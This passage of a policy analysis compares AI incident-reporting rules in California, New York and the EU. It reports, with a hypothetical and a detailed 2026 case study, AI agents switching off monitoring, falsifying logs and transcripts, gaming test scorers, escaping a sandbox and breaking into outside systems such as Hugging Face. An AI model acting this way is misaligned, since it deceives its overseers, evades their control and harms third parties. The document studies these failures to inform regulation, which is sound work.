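The cost of a rule depends largely on how many customers it covers. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. The 2024 proposal risked creating a similar burden on a smaller scale, because it would have covered all foreign customers of a very broad set of services. Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the proposal's requirements "potentially burdensome" in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, and noted that they would extend to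 proxy services and the systems that look up internet addresses. Critics also feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

A frontier-only rule would avoid most of this expense. A $100,000 investigation of the customer in the example would cost less than 0.1% of the bill. Customers could still switch to providers abroad, so Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt similar rules, as countries did for banks through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body.

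Reporting rules can bring in more reports than officials can use. A provider that risked a penalty for missing a dangerous customer, but none for reporting an innocent one, would have an incentive to over-report. If a scheme covered only frontier AI, officials could read every report, provided that the threshold stayed high or the government hired enough people. The 2024 federal budget proposal included $229 million for FinCEN, the U.S. agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, including funds for 350 staff.

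Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud provider would need a stronger incentive, since $500,000 is less than 0.4% of what it would earn from the training run in the example.

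## What incident-reporting rules require

Of the five instruments, only incident reporting deals mainly with what has gone wrong. A cloud provider's records, for example, can show that a large training run took place, but not whether the finished model later did something dangerous. Under incident-reporting rules, someone notices an event, and the company decides whether the law covers it. If it does, the company reports it to an authority by a deadline. The authority can then follow up and share what it learns.

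Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. They found that most systems serve either accountability or learning. Accountability systems require companies to report serious harm to a regulator that can act against them. Learning systems collect many more events, including harmless ones, and usually protect the people who report. Few systems do both, because people who fear a fine have a reason not to report. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they left out attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so their study offers little help with stolen model weights.

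SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical reporting rules, apart from their deadlines. The EU AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 requires reporting for high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, shows that this duty starts only when the postponed rules for those systems do. Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines instead for the companies that sign it.

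### Noticing the event

Suppose a company uses an unreleased frontier model to write code. On May 4, the model switches off a monitoring program during a task and writes in its log that the program crashed. Nobody is hurt. An engineer spots the false entry on May 6, and on May 20 an internal review confirms what happened.

A company with weaker monitoring might never have found the entry. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for identifying them. Since the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The Code is more specific about outside sources. Signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to help customers and other outsiders report problems. None of those sources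 would have revealed the May 4 event, which left traces only in the company's own records.

Reports from several groups help detect harms in the outside world. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California and New York, though officials do not have to review these reports. Few people may think to report to the government. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

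### Deciding whether the event counts

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act show. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- **Tampering or theft:** someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
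- **Loss of control:** a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. Theft and loss of control count only once someone has died or been injured. Property damage alone can count as a catastrophe, but only above $1 billion, and New York does not count a fall in share prices. California's legislators wrote in the same statute that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but most of their definition covers risks that have already turned into harm.

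Whether a deception gets reported depends first on the developer's judgment. The model in the example deceived its developer during ordinary work, so the company has to decide whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither law defines how large an increase must be to count as material. The company might reasonably conclude that the model was only removing an obstacle to its task. If the model had switched off the monitoring program openly, without a false log entry, the deception category would not apply, even though monitoring would have been off for just as long.

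The EU's "serious incident" requires much less harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
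- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Indirectly" covers a doctor who makes a harmful decision because an AI system misread a scan. For property, the draft guidance suggests that the damage should make the thing unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. That threshold is far below $1 billion, but this definition also requires harm. The infrastructure test is especially narrow because the disruption must be irreversible, as when someone has to rebuild a power station. A week-long blackout that engineers fully repaired might not count unless it also hurt someone or damaged property.

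The Code comes closer to what a catastrophic-risk regulator needs, because it sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" whether or not anyone is injured. Such breaches include cyberattacks, the theft of weights and a model's transfer of its own weights out of secure storage. However, the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that a theft is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. That argument seems weak for a company that has signed the Code, since accepting it would leave the separate deadline with little purpose.

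The invented events below show how differently the rules work. The Article 73 column assumes that its reporting duty has begun.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights; nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model secretly switches off monitoring during ordinary work; no harm follows | Report only if the developer sees a materially increased catastrophic risk | No report | No report |
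| A model helps an amateur plan a biological attack; police arrest him before he acts | No report | No report | No report |
| An agent breaks into another company's network and copies files | No report, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion or the deception category applies | Report only if the agent is a high-risk system and one of the listed harms follows | Report within 5 days |
| A high-risk system ranks an emergency call as minor, and the caller dies | No report | Report within 10 days | Report within 10 days if a model with systemic risk led to the death |

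China's rules probably cover none of the first four events. Wei and Heim, writing in July 2025, counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. But the 2023 Chinese rule they describe requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to complain. It concerns a model's output, so it would not cover a stolen model or a disabled monitor.

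### Deadlines and contents

The table below compares the main requirements. The Article 73 column is based on the copy of the provision at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it | As soon as the provider finds a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident | 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
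| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 10 days for a death; 2 days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a breach of law affecting people in several countries | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| Contents | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use | The same | Not listed in the article; the Commission has drafted a template | Dates; harm and victims; chain of events; model; evidence of its role; the company's response; advice to the authorities; later, the root cause and related patterns |
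| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable public-safety authority for 24-hour reports | New York's DIGIT office, with the same exception | The national authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

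If the May 4 event counts, the company in California might say that it discovered the incident on May 20, when the review ended, and report it on June 4. In New York, the engineer's finding on May 6 could support a reasonable belief, which would make the deadline May 9. New York's wording is better because it requires faster reporting and because a company cannot gain time by reviewing the evidence slowly.

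The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its usefulness. A theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone does not trigger it, even if the thief is very dangerous.

The American reports can also contain very little detail. Neither law requires a developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe the repair. A careful company would probably include all of this, but "a model bypassed a monitoring tool during internal use" might satisfy the requirement for a description. The Code's final report must cover the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, so the AI Office would learn something about how well the company's safeguards work as well as what went wrong.

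### What happens after the report

In the nine industries Wei and Heim studied, regulators generally run the mandatory systems. An agency without enforcement powers can more easily win reporters' trust and has less reason to avoid collecting reports that might embarrass it. California chose an emergency-management agency, Cal OES, but the agency can pass reports to other state agencies, so a developer cannot assume that a candid report will stay with Cal OES.

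Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 does not require it to reply or require the developer to investigate further. Article 73 requires more of both the provider and the national authority. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples of such changes. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the Commission of the incident immediately.

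The AI Office will directly receive Article 73 reports on systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July changes. Officials there could then connect an accident in a product with a weakness in the model, which a national authority might struggle to do.

Other developers will learn little from the American reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later and may also recommend changes to the law. Because there are only a few large developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, the annual total might be two or three. An engineer at another company who wanted to prevent the same failure would need to know how it happened, but anonymising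 and aggregating the information tends to remove that detail.

### Public databases and the OECD framework

Volunteers and researchers have collected reports of AI incidents for years, though no law requires them to. Wei and Heim discuss three databases, the best known being the AI Incident Database. People submit incidents, and the organisers filter and publish them. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and the entries often lack the technical information engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

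The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically finds and classifies media reports. It has also written a common framework for reporting incidents. The OECD distinguishes an "AI incident", in which harm occurs, from an "AI hazard", in which harm could have occurred. The May 4 event would be a hazard, but it would not appear in the monitor unless the company published it or an employee told a journalist.

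The European Commission wants Article 73 reporting to follow the OECD framework where possible, which would make records from different countries easier to compare. But the reporting duty covers only serious incidents, so a common format will not add reports of hazards.

Public databases are more useful for harms that victims can see. A regulator could use them, for example, to notice that fraudsters in several countries had started using the same model, or to check whether a company had failed to report a death already in the news. They are a poor source on stolen weights, internal deployment or deceptive behaviour during tests, because these usually leave no public victim.

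### Why near misses matter

Figures from health care suggest that near misses can provide much more evidence than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

At that ratio, a type of AI accident that happens once every ten years would come with about 30 near misses a year. If a new safeguard halved the near misses, a regulator that collected reports of them could probably detect the improvement within a few years, while one that counted only accidents might need decades. Nobody knows the true ratio for frontier AI, and the comparison works only if near misses and accidents have similar causes. Even so, a single well-described near miss can reveal a fault that the developer can fix.

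The Code requires signatories to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The AI Office might therefore not learn that a safeguard had repeatedly failed until a later failure killed someone.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of such events early. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA, the aviation regulator, because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed.

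The American railway regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but the scheme largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection from punishment is therefore not enough. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions. Unions barely exist in AI, and AI developers compete intensely and keep technical details secret.

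These differences suggest building an AI version around individual engineers, who often see a near miss first and may worry less than their employer about giving rivals an advantage. Engineers would still need permission to describe confidential work, and the system would need a host they trust. One candidate is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers, though it might be reluctant to press developers because it depends on those agreements.

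### Would broader rules flood the recipient?

The European Commission defends the narrow EU definition by arguing that, without the word "serious", authorities would receive a stream of reports that need no action. Wei and Heim also warn against thresholds so low that useful reports get lost. A frontier developer's automated monitors might flag thousands of odd actions by its agents in a week, and an emergency agency could do little with them.

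Vague definitions have the opposite danger, because companies can interpret them narrowly. When American car-safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects were safety-related, and one later recalled its cars for the same defects. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which criminals also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

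CIRCIA, the American cyber-incident law of 2022, shows that the details of reporting rules can take years to settle. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the rule that would put these duties into effect. CISA published a proposal in 2024, which would cover about 316,000 organisations according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

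The final rule was due by law in autumn 2025. CISA postponed it to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and then to September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), from the email-security company Paubox, reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1 with its scope still unsettled. On November 10, more than four and a half years after President Biden signed the law, the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

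The delay is only partial evidence against broad AI rules. A lapse in funding for CISA's parent department held up public meetings in the spring, and a definition that must cover hundreds of thousands of hospitals, water companies and banks is much harder to write than one for a small group of AI developers. California avoided such a delay by putting its definitions in the statute, and its reporting duty began about three months after the governor signed the law. However, the definition it adopted leaves out most near misses.

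New York could try to make reporting both fast and broad. Its definition will apply from the first day, and the RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could ask for immediate reports of a few precisely described events, such as any theft of weights or any agent that breaks into an outside system. Developers could list less serious near misses in a quarterly table, grouped by type, and describe one example of each type in full. A developer might challenge this rule in court too, but the volume of reports would be manageable.

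### Would companies still be candid?

People often don't report incidents because they fear how the reports will be used. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. The same fear can lead companies to keep fewer records, which would leave less evidence for investigators and for the companies' own engineers.

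Current AI laws offer limited reassurance to companies that report incidents. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. But the exemptions do not by themselves prevent a court from ordering a company to produce a report in a lawsuit. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

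Full immunity would go too far, because a company that had ignored repeated warnings could report them the day before an accident and escape the consequences. Mandatory reporting with possible penalties can also improve behaviour. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care.

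Developers should probably report serious harm and stolen weights to a regulator, with penalties for failing to report, and near misses to a separate body that cannot punish anyone. The protection should cover only the report, so an investigator who found the same facts in the company's logs could still use them. A developer would therefore gain nothing by relabelling a serious incident as a near miss.

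## How the reporting rules handled the 2026 OpenAI incidents

OpenAI had a real failure of this kind in July 2026, much larger than the invented May 4 event. AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. In California, where OpenAI is based, Cal OES said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

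### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

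The first warning signs came two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents that were probing the internal network during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the agents' notes or see why they mattered.

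The attack followed within days:

- **July 8:** Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.
- **July 10–13:** Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials online and used them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 parts of its live dataset service and copied four private code repositories.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.
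- **July 19:** An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover its own part in it. The discovery began with an alert triggered by agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. That activity was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, which helped confirm the link. This case supports the Code of Practice's advice that companies look for incidents in outside sources as well as their own logs.

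### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but took part anyway.

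The agents also looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all small in scale. This is worrying for any reporting rule, because a company has to reconstruct an incident from its logs before it can report it to a regulator.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, give only the shorter period. The scope excluded the May incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.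 The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether managers should have acted in May or June. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its researchers knew the report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but any invited investigator would face the same trade-off,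 which a legal right of access would remove.

### Why California did not require a report

On August 10 a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and no estimate put the damage near $1 billion.

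It is less clear whether the fourth category, deception, applies. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The faked transcripts could therefore count as deception if fooling a scoring program counts as subverting the developer's controls.

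OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had worked together against an outside company, and some had falsified their records. That seems to be reasonable evidence that models are more likely to escape control, but it is much less certain evidence of a higher risk of more than 50 deaths. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could defend a decision not to report. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on the falsified records.

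It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the main model. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, notes in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that public data are not enough to determine whether the internal model's training passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI says only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

SB 53's quarterly summaries could have given Cal OES some warning, since they cover catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Developers submit the summaries confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's mentioned the events of May and June. Developers also only have to summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, so, as LawAI points out, they can limit what Cal OES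 learns by assessing their internal risks less thoroughly.

Cal OES defended the narrow definition by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair point about ordinary cybercrime. An office that deals with catastrophic AI risk would not need to hear about criminals breaking into an AI company's payroll system. But OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had neither ordered the attack nor noticed it. A rule could cover attacks by models without covering attacks on AI companies in general.

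The table applies each rule to the Hugging Face incident:

| Rule | Did it apply in July 2026? | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | Yes | No, according to Cal OES |
| SB 53, quarterly summaries | Yes | Only of any relevant risk assessment that OpenAI had done |
| RAISE Act | No, it takes effect in January 2027 | Probably not, because it defines incidents in the same words |
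| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, though the AI Office could not enforce it until August | Disputed |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, because OpenAI had signed it | Yes, on the European Commission's reading of "serious incident" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, its start depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems | No |

### Why OpenAI's European report was on uncertain legal ground

The best analysis of the European rules is *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026). It concludes that OpenAI had to report the incident, but only because the incident met two conditions that a similar attack might not.

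The first condition concerns the definition of "serious incident", which legislators wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when they added the rules on general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the definition did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so no report was due. EU law did not class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and there was no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Serious harm to property is the only listed harm that plausibly fits, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents had not damaged any.

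The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code does much the same. The guidelines' examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Bastians and Herbosch infer from the second example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. They also argue that the reporting duty exists to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risk, and that the EU's Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording.

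This reading is persuasive, but neither document binds companies or courts. OpenAI had an extra reason to follow this reading because it had signed the Code, and the Commission has said that signatories can expect "increased trust". A company that had not signed might argue for the literal definition in court.

The second condition is that the incident involve a model the Act covers, which generally means one on the EU market. The internal model alone would probably not have met this condition. Bastians and Herbosch base their argument on GPT-5.6 Sol instead, because the rules also apply when a model leads to an incident indirectly. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to describe every model that played a significant part, including the internal one.

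The timing of Sol's release and its minor role in the attack make this argument awkward. OpenAI released Sol publicly a day after the agents got onto the internet and two days before they first got into Hugging Face's live systems. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and a few others retrieved small amounts of data. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that week, Hugging Face might have suffered nearly the same attack, and OpenAI would have had a good argument that it owed the AI Office no report.

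Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers this kind of testing. Some say the Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market puts tests like OpenAI's outside it, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bastians and Herbosch reply that the Act itself requires adversarial testing, so a model cannot fall outside the Act merely because its developer is testing it. They add that some authors think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, even if the AI Office cannot enforce the rules until the model is released.

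Those replies work for models like Sol but are of little use for a model that nobody plans to sell. The Commission considers that essential internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but this probably would not help either, because OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the internal model, and only for research. The exemption therefore matters most for experimental models, some of which may be more dangerous than anything on sale.

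It is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, because Bastians and Herbosch do not say when it reported. If the company learned of its models' involvement on July 20, the report was due by July 25.

### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

OpenAI's agents had caused trouble outside the company before July. In May they flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Both incidents came to light after the one at Hugging Face.

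| Incident | How the affected organisation or government found out | What OpenAI told the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Not established | Nothing, according to Bastians and Herbosch |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | The Australian government learned of it in September | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | It detected the attack itself; OpenAI contacted it on July 20 about its agents' role | OpenAI reported the incident |

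Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date for Australia. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of around three months is serious even when little harm follows, because the owner of a breached system needs to know what the intruder copied or changed. SB 53 would not have shortened the delay, because it directs reports to state officials and does not require a developer to warn the victim.

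The EU rules may not have covered the two earlier incidents. RubyGems and the portal were not parts of a model or its physical infrastructure, so OpenAI could argue that the breaches fell outside the guidelines. Its lawyers may also have thought the models involved were outside the Act. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that this legal uncertainty at least partly explains the missing report on RubyGems. OpenAI may also have discovered some of these events long after they happened, which would have delayed its reporting deadlines, since the Code counts them from when a company learns of its model's involvement.

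The one incident OpenAI is known to have reported to the AI Office is also the one its victim had already made public. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident as proof that the EU system works. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

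### What one company's record leaves open

The incidents are strong evidence that the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too narrow, since one case is enough to show a gap. Agents broke into another company's live systems without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often models escape control. KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures by late July. Meta has since disclosed one. Other developers may have better containment, worse monitoring or less willingness to disclose failures. We can't tell which from a count of public incidents, and such a count makes candid companies look more dangerous than secretive ones. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether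 anyone was complying with SB 53.

The case also tested only some parts of the reporting rules. Since California did not require a report, nobody learned whether the 15-day reporting deadline is short enough or whether Cal OES could have understood a technical account of the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, but no company ever had to comply with that bill.

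### Proposals to change the rules

LawAI has made the most detailed proposal for SB 53. It wants developers to report four kinds of event as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- someone gains access to, changes or copies the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

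All four are observable, so a developer would no longer have to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Developers would also report deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if the harm involved weapons of mass destruction, serious crime, loss of control or automated AI research. LawAI would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

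The table below applies this definition to what OpenAI's staff saw. It compares SB 53's current 15-day limit with New York's 72-hour limit, assuming each period began when staff noticed the event.

| What staff noticed | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: agents had reached the internet without permission | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: agents were probing the internal network | July 12 | June 30 |
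| July 5: agents had taken control of an internal server | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20: agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

Under the 15-day limit, only the May report would have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face, compared with the first three reports under the 72-hour limit. An official who received those three could have asked why OpenAI was continuing its tests, although SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand an answer. LawAI proposes giving the agency power to investigate.

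These dates hold only if OpenAI would have recognised what it was seeing. In May, the internal team that noticed the agents' activity evidently did not tell the leaders who handled incidents how important it was. A better definition could have helped by giving staff a specific event to look for, such as an agent on the internet without permission, instead of leaving them to judge how important the activity was.

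The phrase "gets around its developer's controls" is too broad, though. An agent that works around a blocked file might technically qualify, and OpenAI's report describes cheating on tasks as a common problem in training and evaluation. The split suggested earlier for New York would work here too. Developers would report immediately only when an agent reaches the internet without permission, gains control of a system outside its test or accesses another organisation's computers, and would list other cases in periodic tables.

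LawAI's other amendments would:

- let Cal OES add new kinds of incident without waiting for legislation;
- apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations and those still in training;
- cover near misses and any other event that the developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security;
- replace the summaries of internal-use risk with quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially;
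- let the state share its findings with other governments and warn other developers.

The second change would remove any doubt about whether the law covered the internal model. The provision on important events still depends on a company's opinion. But because it would add to the list of observable events, a company could not use it to avoid reporting a cyberattack.

OpenAI has called for a stronger law too, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in an August 21 post, the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including break-ins and access to confidential information, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Monitoring would address the slow detection in July, which a wider reporting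 duty alone would not. An expert quoted in the article thought the rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Legislators could accept the proposal and still set lighter duties for smaller developers.

Bastians and Herbosch want the EU's AI Office to confirm in its guidelines that attacks by models count as serious incidents, and to clarify when near misses do. They would also extend reporting to internal models that could foreseeably have a substantial effect in the EU, but they are unsure whether the AI Act permits this. Alternatively, the office could promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

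California has moved furthest towards changing its rules. On September 18, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. He asked them how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the one at Hugging Face (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also asked about outside evaluation and emergency shutdown.

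The recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting, along with mandatory safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement does not define the new reportable incidents, and the usefulness of the change will depend largely on how they are defined. For example, a law that added "loss of control" but still required an injury would also have missed the Hugging Face attack.

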